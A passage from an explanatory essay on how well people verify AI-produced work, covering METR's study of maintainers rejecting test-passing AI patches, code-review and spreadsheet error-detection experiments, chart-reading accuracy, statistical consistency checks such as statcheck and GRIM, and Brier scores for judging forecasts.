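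Maintainers can be too strict or inconsistent, so METR also gave them 47 human-written patches that the projects had already merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR treated 68% as the acceptance rate for good work and divided each model's acceptance rate by it.

Suppose a model passes the tests on 58% of the problems, and the maintainers would accept its patches for 23%, a gap of 35 percentage points. Dividing 23 by 0.68 gives an adjusted acceptance rate of 34%, which reduces the gap to 24 points. METR also found average gaps of 35 points before the adjustment and 24 points after it.

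The maintainers gave a reason for each rejection. Some patches were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, which the tests weren't designed to detect. Others passed the tests even though they broke something else in the program or didn't fix the reported problem.

The maintainers' verdicts were noisy too, since they approved only 68% of the merged human patches. If all those patches were sound, the other 32% were false alarms. Most of these rejections were probably about finishing touches, because the maintainers rated the human patches, on average, as 90% of the way to being acceptable. As with proofs, it would help to ask separately whether the code works and whether it is good enough to merge.

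The adjustment assumes that maintainers turn down good AI patches as often as good human ones, which may not be true. The 68% also comes from only 47 patches, so sampling error alone could put the true figure anywhere between about 55% and 81%. In the example above, the gap would then be between 16 and 30 points, so the tests would still have overstated how much of the model's work was ready to use.

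The maintainers couldn't run the tests, although METR told them that the patches had passed, so they may have rejected some working code because they misread it. The models also had only one attempt at each problem, whereas a human programmer can usually revise a patch after hearing objections. METR says that better prompting might fix many of the faults. The newest models in the study date from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since, so the gap could be much smaller now. The study is better evidence that tests and maintainers check for different things than of how good AI-written code is today.

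### Why most review comments are about maintainability

Tests don't measure how easy code is to understand and change, but a well-known result seems to show that people are good at judging this. *What Types of Defects Are Really Discovered in Code Reviews?* (Mäntylä and Lassenius, 2009) studied nine reviews at a software company and 23 by groups of students. Excluding false alarms, 77% of the issues that the company's reviewers found concerned how easy the code was to understand or change, and 23% concerned what it did. For the students, the figures were 85% and 15%.

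Other studies have found much the same. *Modern Code Reviews in Open-source Projects* classified more than 1,400 changes resulting from reviews in two projects, and about 75% were for maintainability. *Studying Quality Improvements Recommended via Manual and Automated Code Review* (Crupi, Tufano and Bavota, 2026) examined 447 comments in which reviewers asked for an improvement. Of these, 266 asked for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does). Requests to fix bugs were the second most common.

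We can't conclude from these studies that people judge structure well and detail badly, because the studies count only the faults that reviewers found, not the ones they missed. Suppose some code contains 90 maintainability faults and 10 functional ones. If reviewers catch 30% of the maintainability faults and 80% of the functional ones, they will report 27 and 8. That is a split of 77% to 23%, close to the published figures, even though these reviewers are far better at finding functional faults.

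The mix of faults probably explains much of the result. The company's programmers had tried out their features before each review, so the most obvious bugs were already gone. The students had also tested their code, and each group submitted the version with the best grade, which depended on how few failures it had. Reviewers found a larger share of functional faults in an earlier study, where tests before the review had ensured only minimal functionality. Mäntylä and Lassenius think the difference in testing is the likely reason.

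They also counted anything a review team agreed was a quality problem, including misplaced blank lines. About a tenth of the maintainability issues involved layout, which a formatting program can mostly fix. Many of the others need judgment. For example, the company's reviewers sometimes suggested a simpler way to do a calculation, or noticed that two pieces of code did the same job by different methods, which a tool that looks for repeated text would miss.

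So the 77% describes what is left for people to find once a program has passed some tests. That is a reason to have people read for maintainability after testing, but the figure doesn't measure what share of the maintainability faults they catch.

### Planted bugs and security flaws

Researchers have measured detection rates by planting faults in code and asking programmers to review it. In *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?*, Braz, Fregnan and colleagues (2021) gave 146 people, most of them professional developers, about 140 lines of code for managing employees' holidays. Each version contained one of two security flaws and an ordinary bug that appeared only in a rare case.

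In one version, the program pasted an employee's ID directly into a database command, so someone who typed part of a command instead of an ID could make the database return records it shouldn't. This flaw, called SQL injection, is a standard textbook example. In the other version, the program didn't check the range of a quantity, so a user could gain an unfair advantage by entering a negative number.

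In one experiment, reviewers didn't know at first that the topic was security. After their first review, the researchers told them that the code contained a security flaw and let those who had missed it look again. In a second experiment, described in *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two other flaws in one piece of code and gave it to 150 people. The code protected passwords with MD5, an outdated algorithm that attackers can break, and it wrote sensitive data into an error message. The researchers told some reviewers from the start to look for security problems and gave the others no special instructions.

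| Planted fault | Found without a hint | Found with a hint |
|---|---|---|
| SQL injection | 65% | 81% |
| Ordinary bug in a rare case | 52% | |
| Unchecked quantity | 21% | 32% |
| Outdated password algorithm | 21% | 62% |
| Sensitive data in an error message | 3% | 46% |

For the SQL injection and the unchecked quantity, the second column gives the total after both looks. The figures for the unchecked quantity come from the paper's counts, 14 of 66 people at first and 7 more later, although its text gives the first figure as 18%. The 3% for the error message is one person out of about 33.

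Looking for security problems helps people find them. Braz and colleagues report that reviewers told to look for security problems were eight times more likely to find a flaw, but the eightfold figure compares odds, not probabilities. The share who found the flaw rose about threefold for the password algorithm and about fifteenfold for the error message. Many who missed a flaw said they had been thinking about something else, such as readability. One reviewer who missed the password problem assumed there would be "some separate security assessment".

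Some reviewers in the second experiment also received one of two checklists, one of which was short and tailored to the planted flaws. Neither worked better than the simple instruction alone. Most of the reviewers who missed the password problem despite having a checklist blamed a lack of knowledge, and one had thought MD5 was a good choice. A checklist can remind reviewers to look at the password algorithm, but it won't help much if they don't know which algorithms are safe.

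The SQL injection and the unchecked quantity both come from a missing check on user input, yet reviewers were three times as likely to find the SQL injection. Programmers have learned to recognise the dangerous database command, which is visible in the code, but to find the other flaw they have to think of entering a negative number. This may also be why readers of AI explanations had the most trouble with omissions.

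Tools could have done some of this work. Security scanners have rules for database commands built from user input and for outdated algorithms. They are much less likely to detect the unchecked quantity, because whether a number can sensibly be negative depends on what it represents. The specification should define whether negative values are allowed, and then a test can try −1.

Everyone in these experiments reviewed flawed code, so the results don't show how often reviewers raise false alarms. Telling people to look for security problems may also have made them more suspicious of sound code. The researchers excluded people who hadn't taken the task seriously, and reviewers with a backlog of work may do worse. Reviewers do miss bugs in real projects. *Which bugs are missed in code reviews* (2022) identified 187 bugs in 173 pull requests that had already passed review, but its data don't show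 what share of all bugs that was.

The experiments show that one reviewer's detection rate can range from 3% to 65%, depending on the fault, so a single figure for human code review would leave out most of what a team needs to know. They don't settle whether people are better at checking structure than detail, because nobody planted comparable faults of both kinds in the same code.

### Starting from an AI's review

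Many teams now have reviewers start from an AI's comments. Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested this with GPT-4, now a very old model. They planted 48 faults in 12 short programs, and 29 developers carried out 72 reviews. About two thirds to three quarters of the faults concerned maintainability, and the rest were bugs.

In a third of the reviews, the developers worked alone. In another third, they started from a review by GPT-4 and could keep, change or delete its comments. In the rest, they started from a list of all the planted faults. The researchers had written this list but presented it as an AI's work.

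Developers working alone found a median of 50% of the planted faults. Those who started from GPT-4's review also found a median of 50%, but that review already contained 42% of the faults on average, so they added very little to it. If they had searched as thoroughly as the developers working alone, and the faults they missed had been unrelated to the ones GPT-4 missed, they would have ended up with about 71%.

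Developers who started from GPT-4's review seem to have searched mainly in the places it flagged. Between them, they commented on 371 different lines of code, compared with 484 for developers working alone. They kept 89% of the issues GPT-4 raised. They reported more issues in total than developers working alone, but the extra ones were mostly minor, and they were no better at finding the serious planted faults. One bug that GPT-4 missed was a hexadecimal conversion that used base 8 instead of base 16.

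People kept 89% of the AI's findings, which isn't necessarily over-reliance, since most of the findings may have been valid. The clearer sign of over-reliance is that they stopped looking elsewhere. But they were no more confident in their reviews than people working alone, so they don't seem to have believed the AI had done the whole job.

The AI's review didn't save time either. Reviews took 42 minutes on average without it and 56 minutes with it. Reviewers given the complete list of faults still averaged 57 minutes, presumably because they had to read each comment and compare it with the code. These differences weren't statistically significant, but with 24 reviews in each group, a moderate effect in either direction could have gone undetected.

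Tufano and colleagues recommend that reviewers read the code themselves before looking at the AI's comments. They didn't test this order, but it should keep the comments from narrowing reviewers' attention. It should also help because a person and an AI can find different faults, which makes using both worthwhile if neither narrows the other's search. Crupi and colleagues found that, on real pull requests, a slightly later version of GPT-4 repeated only 10% of what human reviewers had asked for, while about four in ten of its other comments that they examined were worthwhile.

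Later research at companies has mostly collected developers' opinions. *Rethinking Code Review Workflows with LLM Assistance* (2025) reports that developers at WirelessCar, a Swedish software company, generally preferred to have the AI's review first, though this depended on how well they knew the code and how serious the change was. Tufano and colleagues advise against that order. In *Automated Code Review Using Large Language Models at Ericsson* (2025), four of nine developers said that an AI review tool saved them time. These opinions affect whether people will use a tool, but developers can't report the faults that they and the tool both missed. Today's models find far more faults than GPT-4 did, so starting from their comments may well increase the number found, but it could also make people search even less for the rest.

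### Reading changes that an AI wrote

Most of the experiments above used code that people had written or adapted. *Trust-Calibrated Code Review* (2026) says that AI-written changes tend to be larger and to affect more files. It also points out that reviewers can learn a colleague's strengths and weaknesses over time. An AI's abilities are less even, and it presents every part of a change with the same confidence, so reviewers, like referees of AI-written proofs, get few hints about where to look hardest.

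Knowing that an AI wrote the code may not make reviewers more effective. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (2026) reports an eye-tracking experiment in which reviewers read short Python files with planted faults. People had written all the code, but some reviewers saw parts of it labelled as AI-generated. Reviewers spent more time on the labelled parts but didn't scrutinise them differently.

The number of comments on a pull request is also a poor measure of how well reviewers checked it. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) compares reviews of AI-written and human-written changes, and separates comments that evaluate the code from those that don't. A team that wants to know whether its reviewers are finding faults would learn more by planting some in the code than by counting comments.

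In *What Is Code Review For?*, the software developer Glyph goes further and argues that code review isn't for catching bugs at all. People get tired and overlook what they aren't expecting, so Glyph would leave logical errors to tests and common security mistakes to scanners. This goes too far, because METR's maintainers found broken code that had passed its tests, and about half of the reviewers caught the ordinary bug that Braz and colleagues planted. But the other half missed it, so review is a poor final check.

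Glyph's more useful suggestion is to treat a bug found in review as a sign that an automatic check is missing. An AI often won't remember the criticism next time, as a human colleague might, and asking it to write the code again means reviewing everything again. If a reviewer notices that the library's function skips the last book, they should correct the loop and also add the case of a single late book to the tests, so that the tests catch the error if the next version brings it back.

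## Checking charts, tables and reported numbers

People who ask an AI to analyse data often don't look at the code it writes, so they have to judge the analysis from a chart, a table or a few numbers in a sentence. This can involve reading a value off a chart, deciding whether a pattern is real or redoing a calculation, and people are much better at some of these than at others.

### Reading values off a chart

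Charts turn numbers into visible features, such as the height of a bar or the angle of a pie slice. Cleveland and McGill (1984), in *Graphical Perception*, measured how accurately people can turn these features back into numbers. They marked two parts of a chart and asked people which was smaller and what percentage it was of the larger. If two bars stand for 20 and 50, the right answer is 40%. People had to answer at a glance, without measuring.

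In one experiment, 51 people judged 50 bar charts. In some charts, the marked bars stood on the same baseline, so people could compare the positions of their tops. In others, the marked parts were segments of stacked bars that started at different heights, so people had to compare lengths. In another experiment, 51 people read the same numbers from bar charts and pie charts, where they had to compare angles.

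Cleveland and McGill scored each answer with the formula

log₂(|judged percentage − true percentage| + 1/8)

If the true answer is 40% and someone says 47%, the error is 7 percentage points and the score is log₂(7 + 1/8), or about 2.8. Each increase of 1 in the score means roughly twice the error. The 1/8 is added because an exact answer would otherwise require the logarithm of zero.

The average scores correspond to errors of about 2.5 to 3.5 percentage points for position and 5 to 6.5 points for length, and in the other experiment, about 2 points for bars and 4 for pie slices. Errors of more than about 16 points were five times as common with lengths, and seven times as common with angles, as they were with positions.

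Cleveland and McGill ranked ways of showing numbers in charts by how accurately people read them. Position on a shared scale comes first, followed by position on separate but identical scales. Length, direction and angle tie for third. Area is fourth, volume and curvature tie for fifth, and shading and colour saturation are last. Their experiments tested only position against length and position against angle, so the rest of the ranking relies on earlier work in psychology and their own reasoning.

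In 2010, Heer and Bostock repeated the task with people paid to do small online jobs, in *Crowdsourcing Graphical Perception*. They collected 3,481 answers on 70 charts, from about 50 people per chart. The bar charts ranked in the same order as before. People judged positions more accurately than angles, and angles more accurately than areas, which were shown as bubbles. Angles were no harder to judge than lengths, consistent with their tie in the original ranking.

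Only 14 of the 3,481 answers (0.4%) were wrong about which part was smaller. Cleveland and McGill had counted only four such mistakes in their bar-chart experiment. But people typically misjudged the ratio by several points. These results fit the popular hypothesis that people judge structure well and detail badly.

The order was easy to see in these charts, though, because the marked parts differed a lot. In Cleveland and McGill's bar charts, the smaller part was never more than 83% of the larger. When two bars are nearly equal, people also have trouble telling which is taller. Under Weber's law, the smallest difference in length that people can notice is proportional to the length itself, so the 3% difference between bars 90 and 93 mm tall is hard to see. Putting each bar inside a frame 100 mm tall makes the difference easy to see, because the empty spaces above the bars are 10 and 7 mm,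 a difference of 30%.

Readers also differ widely in ways that average results don't show. In *The Risks of Ranking*, Davis, Pu and colleagues had 109 people make 1,200 judgments each from bar charts, pie charts, stacked bars and bubbles. The median error was about 5 points for every type of chart. Ordinary bar charts were about 2 points more accurate on average than the others, but individual people's average errors varied by about as much. Only about 22% of people would share the average ranking of the four types, and 20 to 25% would do better with another type than with ordinary bar charts.

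Choosing a better chart helps a little, but people still can't read values precisely enough to check them. If an AI draws a bar at 45 when the correct value is 42, most readers won't notice. About 70% of the answers Davis and colleagues collected were multiples of five, so many people weren't trying to be more exact than that. A program can compare every bar with the data and find any difference.

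### Noticing something and measuring it

Cleveland and McGill say that charts are useful mainly for showing patterns, and that tables are better for reading exact values. People can't always accurately judge the features of a chart that catch their attention.

In *Revisiting Channel Effectiveness*, Lee, Park and colleagues (2026) tested the same 105 people on noticing differences and measuring values. To test noticing, they showed 20 shapes for a tenth of a second and asked whether one was different. People were right 91.7% of the time when the odd one differed in area, the best result for any feature, and 80.3% when it differed in length. Guessing would give 50%. To test measuring, they showed a single shape and asked for its value on a scale. Area ranked second to last of nine conditions, with a typical error of about 19 points, compared with 9 for the position of a mark on a line.

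Much of the error in judging area was systematic. According to the curve that Lee and colleagues fitted to the answers, people would judge a square with 25% of the largest possible area to have about 56% of it. They may have been comparing side lengths, since that square's sides are 50% as long as the largest square's. Heer and Bostock also suspected that people were comparing sides when they found that squares were the hardest rectangles to compare.

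In the noticing result, people may have responded to brightness instead of size, because a larger shape covers more of the screen and changes how bright that part looks. They also knew what kind of difference to look for, and all the other shapes were identical. Bubbles in a real chart come in many sizes, which makes an unusual one harder to spot. A bubble chart can still suggest where to look, but a table is a better source for the number.

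### Is the pattern real?

People easily see patterns in random data. Suppose an AI reports that an ice-cream shop sells more on hot days and shows a scatter plot with a dot for each day. The dots could seem to trend upwards even if temperature had no effect on sales.

The lineup protocol tests whether a pattern is stronger than chance would usually produce. For the ice-cream shop, a program randomly shuffles the sales figures among the days, which breaks any link with temperature, and plots the result. It does this 19 times and hides the real plot among the 19 random ones. Then somebody who hasn't seen the real plot picks the one that looks most different. If sales have no link with temperature, the real plot is one more random arrangement, and the viewer has a 1 in 20, or 5%, chance of picking it. Picking it is therefore evidence of a real link.

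Several viewers give stronger evidence than one. *Human Factors Influencing Visual Statistical Inference* (Majumder, Hofmann and Cook, 2014) describes a lineup of one real plot and 19 random ones, in which 12 of 72 people picked the real plot. Guessing would produce an average of 3.6. The paper gives the probability of at least 12 people picking it by chance as 0.0077. That probability would be much smaller if the 72 choices were independent, but everyone saw the same random plots. If those plots all happened to look dull, the real one would stand out to everybody.

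That lineup compared the 2012 US presidential election result with results simulated from the polls. An ordinary simulation from the same polls gave a probability of about 0.053, while one based on another set of polls showed no sign that the result was unusual. A lineup can show only that the real data differ from one kind of random data. If an AI makes the random plots from poor assumptions, ordinary data may look remarkable.

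In ten experiments, Majumder and colleagues found that some people were much better than others at picking out the real plot. Practice made people faster but no more accurate, so recruiting more viewers is probably better than training one.

### Tests that are more sensitive than people

Standard statistical tests can also detect patterns, often weaker ones than people can. *A Plot is Worth a Thousand Tests* (Li, Cook and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on residual plots. A residual is the difference between an actual value and a model's prediction. If the model is good, the residuals form a shapeless band around zero. A curve in the band means the model missed a bend in the data, and a fan or butterfly shape means its errors are larger for some predictions than for others.

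The researchers collected 7,974 judgments from 443 people, each of whom looked at 20 lineups. They had built a fault into the model behind almost every real plot, sometimes obvious and sometimes almost invisible. The table shows how often each method indicated a fault at the usual 5% threshold.

| Fault in the model | Standard test | People viewing lineups |
|---|---|---|
| Missed curve | 69% | 32% |
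| Uneven spread | 76% | 56% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the tests are too sensitive, because many of the faults that only the tests detected were too small to matter. But all of those faults were real, so the tests had the higher detection rate. Li and colleagues judged which faults mattered partly by looking at example plots, which favours a method that relies on doing the same. They didn't measure whether ignoring the smaller faults would lead anyone to a wrong conclusion.

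Whether the extra sensitivity helps depends on what the model is for. Suppose an AI fits a straight line to the sizes and prices of 10,000 houses, but the true relationship bends slightly, so the line is off by about $500 on a $400,000 house. With that much data, a test may well reject the line. Someone pricing a typical house can ignore the bend, but someone pricing a house twice as large as any in the data could make a serious error, because the bend may have a much larger effect at that size. The test detects the bend but doesn't measure the error it causes, so the next step is to estimate the error in the prediction that matters.

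Each test is also designed to detect a particular fault, and it can miss others or reject a model for the wrong reason. With its usual setting, the test for curves did poorly on a curve with many turns. In an example from Li and colleagues, the test for uneven spread rejected a model whose only fault was a missed curve. People looking at a lineup don't have to know in advance what shape to look for. In one lineup with only 50 data points, they picked out a butterfly shape that the test narrowly failed to detect. A sensible approach is to run the tests, then use a lineup to see what kind of fault the model has and whether it is large.

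### Errors in spreadsheets

Tables of numbers are harder to check by eye, because a wrong number usually looks much like a right one. *What We Don't Know About Spreadsheet Errors Today* (2016) reports that people who inspected spreadsheets found 60% of the errors on average, across nine experiments with more than 1,000 participants in total. Office workers often look over a spreadsheet quickly for anything unreasonable, but *Recommended Practices for Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 2007) found no evidence that this catches even the most serious errors.

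People find more errors when they work in a team. *Applying Code Inspection to Spreadsheet Testing* (Panko, 1999) describes an experiment in which 60 students looked for eight planted errors. They found 63% of the errors when working alone and 83% when they met in groups of three. If three people each find 63% and miss errors independently, together they should find about 95%. The lower result suggests that group members tended to miss the same errors.

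*The Detection of Human Spreadsheet Errors by Humans versus Inspection (Auditing) Software* (Aurigemma and Panko, 2010) studied accidental errors because planted ones may be unrealistic. Students each inspected one of 44 spreadsheets in which other students had tried to project a company's income. The inspectors found 56% of the 97 errors.

The errors fell into two kinds. In a planning error, the author intends the wrong formula, such as one that charges tax on sales instead of profit. In an execution error, the author intends the right formula but types a wrong number or clicks on the wrong cell. The inspectors found 48% of the planning errors and 69% of the execution errors. Planning errors are roughly faults of structure and execution errors roughly faults of detail, so this result is the opposite of what the popular hypothesis predicts.

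There were only 16 execution errors, so the difference could be chance. But *Spreadsheet Errors* (2008) reports a similar result from Panko's 1999 experiment. Participants caught close to 90% of typing and pointing mistakes in short formulas, but a far smaller share of logic errors and omissions.

Aurigemma and Panko also tried two programs that flag suspicious cells, one of them built into Excel. Five students who already knew the locations of the errors judged whether each program had usefully flagged them. Only one student credited the programs with flagging any errors, and that student credited them with five. The paper reports a success rate of 0.52%, which is five divided by 970, the number of chances for a student to credit a program with an error. Dividing by the 97 errors instead gives about 5%, which is a fairer comparison with the inspectors' 56% but still very poor.

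The inspectors were worse at finding planning errors than execution errors, but far better than the programs at finding either. It can therefore be right to have people check structure, even if it is what they check worst. But these programs only search for suspicious patterns, and a program that recalculates the results from the original data would find many errors these programs miss.

In another experiment, Warren Anderson planted 15 errors in a spreadsheet and gave it to 65 people and 11 error-checking tools. People found 37% of the errors on average and the tools found 27%, but which did better depended on the error. The table gives some of the results, as Aurigemma and Panko report them.

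| Planted error | Found by people | Found by tools |
|---|---|---|
| Number stored as text | 15% | 82% |
| Formula adds instead of multiplying | 38% | 55% |
| Formula leaves out a variable | 58% | 18% |
| Operations done in the wrong order | 57% | 9% |
| Typing error in the data | 32% | 0% |

People were better here at noticing a missing variable than a mistyped number, probably because a reader can sometimes see that a formula doesn't use a labelled row. Readers can't spot a mistyped number in the data without the original records. When the author forgets a cost entirely and the spreadsheet has no row for it, the omission is as hard to see as the omissions in written arguments.

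A spreadsheet study by Powell, Baker and Lawson is weaker evidence for tools than it seems. In 50 spreadsheets from real organisations, only 17.8% of the errors found came from people reading the formulas. The inspectors ran the programs first and then read the remaining formulas, so the easiest errors had already been found. As with comments in code review, the figure is a share of the errors found, not a detection rate. Another 43% came from maps of the spreadsheet's layout, which a program draws but a person has to interpret. The inspectors also hadn't asked the people who built the spreadsheets what they were for, so they probably missed many planning errors.

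### Errors that peer reviewers miss

Scientific reviewers have to judge a study's design as well as its numbers. *What errors do peer reviewers detect* describes an experiment with 607 reviewers for the BMJ, a medical journal. The researchers planted nine major and five minor errors of method in each of three papers. Reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, or 29%. Some reviewers then received training, which had little effect, and the averages for the second and third papers were 2.71 and 3.0.

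Reviewers may check a paper less carefully when they like its result. Science News' *Journal bias* describes a trial by Gwendolyn Emerson and colleagues in which more than 200 reviewers each read one of two versions of a made-up paper with five planted errors. In one version a treatment made a difference, and in the other it didn't. Reviewers caught an average of 0.41 errors in the positive version and 0.85 in the other, according to Global Family Doctor's *Positive outcome bias in peer review of journal submissions*. They also scored the methods section higher in the positive version, although it was identical in both.

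That is a detection rate of 8% for the positive version and 17% for the other. The higher rate may partly reflect a greater willingness to object, as it did when people read an AI's argument for a verdict they disliked.

Reviewers found about 30% of the major design faults in the BMJ papers, and people inspecting spreadsheets found about 60% of the errors there. These rates don't show that design faults are twice as hard to find as numerical ones, because the inspectors had a single task, while a reviewer also has to consider whether a paper is new, important and clear. Many of the spreadsheet errors were also faults of logic rather than wrong numbers.

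Comparisons within one task are more informative, and they suggest that experience affects which errors people detect. *Error detection by industry-specialized teams during sequential audit review* compared senior staff at accounting firms with the managers above them. The seniors detected more mechanical errors, and the managers detected more conceptual ones. A firm that relied on only one group to check its work would miss some errors that the other finds.

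### Numbers that can't be right

Readers can find some errors without the data, because the numbers in a report don't fit together. Two of the papers described above contain examples. Cleveland and McGill found that errors for length were 1.4 to 2.5 times as large as errors for position, but they describe this as "40%-250% larger". A factor of 2.5 is only 150% larger. Aurigemma and Panko list 81 planning errors and 16 execution errors, which account for all 97 errors, but then say that four errors fitted neither group. Their table of Powell's results gives a total of 100%, but its rows add up to 97.8%.

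None of these slips changes a paper's main conclusion. A reader could easily miss them, but can find them in seconds with a calculator. Researchers have written programs that check for two other kinds of inconsistency.

Statcheck, by Sacha Epskamp and Michèle Nuijten, recalculates p-values. A p-value is the probability of getting a result at least as extreme as the one observed if there were no real effect, and many researchers treat values below 0.05 as evidence of an effect. Reports often give the p-value with the numbers that determine it. For example, an AI might compare two groups of 15 people and report "t(28) = 1.90, p = .03". The t value is the difference between the groups' averages divided by its standard error, a measure of how much that difference would vary by chance. The 28 is the total number of people minus two.

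These two numbers give a p-value of about 0.068, not 0.03, so the result misses the usual 0.05 threshold for significance. Rounding can't explain the discrepancy, because any t that rounds to 1.90 gives a p-value close to 0.07. But the reported figure may be correct if the analysis was meant to look for a difference in one direction only. The calculation here counts differences in either direction, and a one-sided test would halve the p-value to 0.034, which rounds to 0.03. A person then has to find out whether the researchers chose the one-sided test before seeing the data.

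The GRIM test, by Nick Brown and James Heathers, checks whether a reported average is possible. Suppose 20 people rate a product with a whole number from 1 to 5, and an AI reports an average of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, and dividing a whole number by 20 gives a multiple of 0.05. The nearest possible averages are 3.45 and 3.50, so 3.48 is impossible.

A failed GRIM check doesn't show which number is wrong. If 21 people answered and their ratings added up to 73, the average would be 3.476, which rounds to 3.48. So the AI may have calculated the average correctly and misreported the number of people.

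The GRIM check works best on small groups. With 20 people, only 20 of the 100 possible pairs of decimals can occur, so GRIM would catch 80% of wrong averages if their decimals were random. With 50 people it would catch half, and with 100 or more it would catch none, because every two-decimal average is possible. It also requires whole-number answers. If each person's score is the average of five ratings, 20 people supply 100 ratings, so the check is useless.

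Both checks test only whether the reported numbers agree with each other. If an AI invents a t-value and then calculates the correct p-value from it, statcheck won't flag the result. Recalculating results from the data is better, so these checks are most useful when the data aren't available, for example when an AI quotes results from a published study.

### Checking an AI's analysis

Suppose a clinic starts sending text reminders to its patients and asks an AI whether they have reduced missed appointments. The AI reports that missed appointments fell by 6%, and it shows a chart with a tall bar for the ten weeks before the reminders and a much shorter one for the ten weeks after. The clinic's records contain these figures:

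| | Before reminders | After reminders |
|---|---|---|
| Appointments | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Missed | 180 | 120 |
| Cancelled on the day, slot left empty | 60 | 110 |

The first step is to recalculate every figure in the report from the data and the figure's definition, because rerunning the AI's code would repeat its mistakes. The share of missed appointments fell from 18% to 12%, which is 6 percentage points, or one third, so reporting the fall as "6%" is wrong. Aurigemma and Panko point out that for a complicated spreadsheet, the only way to know the right results may be to build a second one.

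Recalculating won't reveal errors in the data themselves, so someone should compare a random sample of entries with the original records. If 2% of the entries are wrong, a sample of 100 has about an 87% chance of including at least one of them.

The next step is to have a program redraw the chart from the recalculated figures, with the vertical axis starting at zero. The AI's axis started at 10%, so the bars were 8 and 2 units tall. Even a reader who compared their heights perfectly would have concluded that the first figure was four times as large as the second, when it was one and a half times as large.

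The reader can then compare the pattern with random versions of it. A program can plot the share of missed appointments for each of the 20 weeks, and make 19 more plots by shuffling the weeks. If colleagues who haven't seen the data can pick out the real plot, the drop is probably more than ordinary weekly variation. This doesn't show that the reminders caused the drop, because the real plot would also stand out if missed appointments had already been falling for months.

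Finally, a person has to ask whether the analysis measured the right quantity. The clinic wants to reduce missed appointments because an empty slot wastes a doctor's time, but a slot also stays empty when a patient cancels too late for anyone else to use it. The number of slots left empty for either reason fell only from 240 to 230. Many of the patients who got a reminder may have cancelled late instead of failing to turn up. It helps to ask this question before doing the other checks, because the clinic may decide that it needs a different analysis.

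## Judging forecasts and probabilities

The clinic could check its analysis against its appointment records, but a forecast can't be checked until the event happens. Even then, a single outcome can refute only a forecast of 0% or 100%. If an AI gives a 70% chance of rain and the day stays dry, the forecast may still have been as good as possible, because on average three in ten days with a sound 70% forecast stay dry. *Brier Scores*, a set of university course slides, recommends judging forecasters on many predictions instead of one.

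### Checks before the outcome

Suppose the town has started building its footbridge and asks an AI when the bridge will open. The AI gives an 80% chance that it will open by December 31. It explains that the permit, the steel delivery and the weather all have to work out, and it gives each a 90% chance. When the town asks about the following March 31, the AI says 75%.

The town should first define what counts as opening. If the mayor cuts a ribbon in December but the public can't cross until February, people will disagree about whether the forecast came true and won't be able to score it.

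Somebody who knows the project should also ask whether the AI considered the right factors. Listing those factors before rereading the explanation helps, because missing ones are hard to notice while reading. For example, if the contractor is close to bankruptcy, that probably matters more than the weather.

People can check the arithmetic with a calculator. If the three conditions are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or about 73%. The AI's figure of 80% is possible if the problems tend to occur together, since the chance would rise to 90% if they always did. But the AI should explain why they would overlap.

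The base rate is the share of similar cases in which the event happened. If 8 of the town's last 20 building projects finished on time, the base rate is 40%, and the AI needs a good reason to forecast 80%. A program can count the projects, but somebody has to decide which ones are similar enough to include, because the base rate for bridges alone might be quite different.

Finally, the two forecasts contradict each other. A bridge that opens by December 31 has also opened by the following March 31, so the later date can't have the lower probability. A program could check thousands of forecasts for contradictions like this one, though it couldn't identify which forecast to change.

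*External Correspondence* (Yates, 1982) distinguishes forecasts that obey the rules of probability from forecasts that agree with what happens. Before the outcome is known, people can check only whether a forecast obeys the rules, and one that does may still be inaccurate. For example, an AI that gives a bridge a 99% chance of opening and a 1% chance of not opening is consistent, even if the town has run out of money to finish it.

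### Brier scores and calibration

The Brier score is the usual measure of how well forecasts agree with events. For a yes/no question it is (f − o)², where f is the forecast probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't, while a forecast of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

Conventions differ, so scores are comparable only if they were calculated in the same way. *Who has the best probabilities?* (2025) reverses the sign so that higher scores are better, and applies the score to a football match with three possible results. If the team wins, a forecast of 50% for a win and 25% each for a draw and a loss scores −(0.5² + 0.25² + 0.25²) / 2 = −0.1875.

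Suppose an event has a true chance p and someone forecasts q. Their expected Brier score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

The term p(1 − p) comes from chance, and no forecaster can avoid it. The term (q − p)² is the penalty for giving the wrong probability. It is zero only when q equals p, so forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probability they believe. For events with a true chance of 70%, a forecast of 70% has an expected score of 0.21, and a forecast of 80% has 0.22.

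An AI is well calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the events happen. For example, it should rain on about 70% of the days for which the AI said 70%, and likewise for its other probabilities. In a town where it rains on 30% of days, an AI that says 30% every morning is perfectly calibrated but can't help anyone decide when to take an umbrella. The Brier score also rewards distinguishing wet days from dry ones, such as by saying 90% before most wet days and 5% before most dry ones.

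### How many outcomes it takes

The gap between 0.21 and 0.22 is small compared with the effect of luck on a single question. The forecaster who says 80% beats the one who says 70% by 0.05 when the event happens (0.04 against 0.09) and loses by 0.15 when it doesn't (0.64 against 0.49). If the true chance is 70%, the 80% forecaster loses by an average of 0.01 per question, but the difference on a single question has a standard deviation of about 0.092.

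The standard error of the average gap over n independent questions is 0.092 divided by the square root of n. The expected gap of 0.01 reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for evidence of a real difference, after about 340 questions. After 100 questions, the worse forecaster would still be ahead about 11% of the time and tied about 5% of the time.

The table shows how quickly the number changes with the size of the mistake. Each row compares a mistaken forecast with a forecast of 70%, which is the true chance.

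| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Questions for the gap to reach two standard errors |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 0.2125 | About 1,340 |
| 80% | 0.22 | About 340 |
| 90% | 0.25 | About 84 |

Someone who says 90% every time does no better than someone who says 50% every time. It still takes 84 outcomes to reliably tell them apart from the better forecaster.

Checking a forecaster against their own claims can take fewer outcomes than comparing two forecasters. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* proposes comparing a forecaster's score with the score they should expect if their probabilities are right. Someone who always says 80% should expect 0.16. If the events really happen 70% of the time, they will average 0.22, and this gap reaches two standard errors after about 84 questions. Comparing them with a forecaster who says 70% takes about 340, because that comparison tests whether events happen more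 or less than 75% of the time. The true rate is only 5 points from 75%, but 10 points from the claimed 80%.

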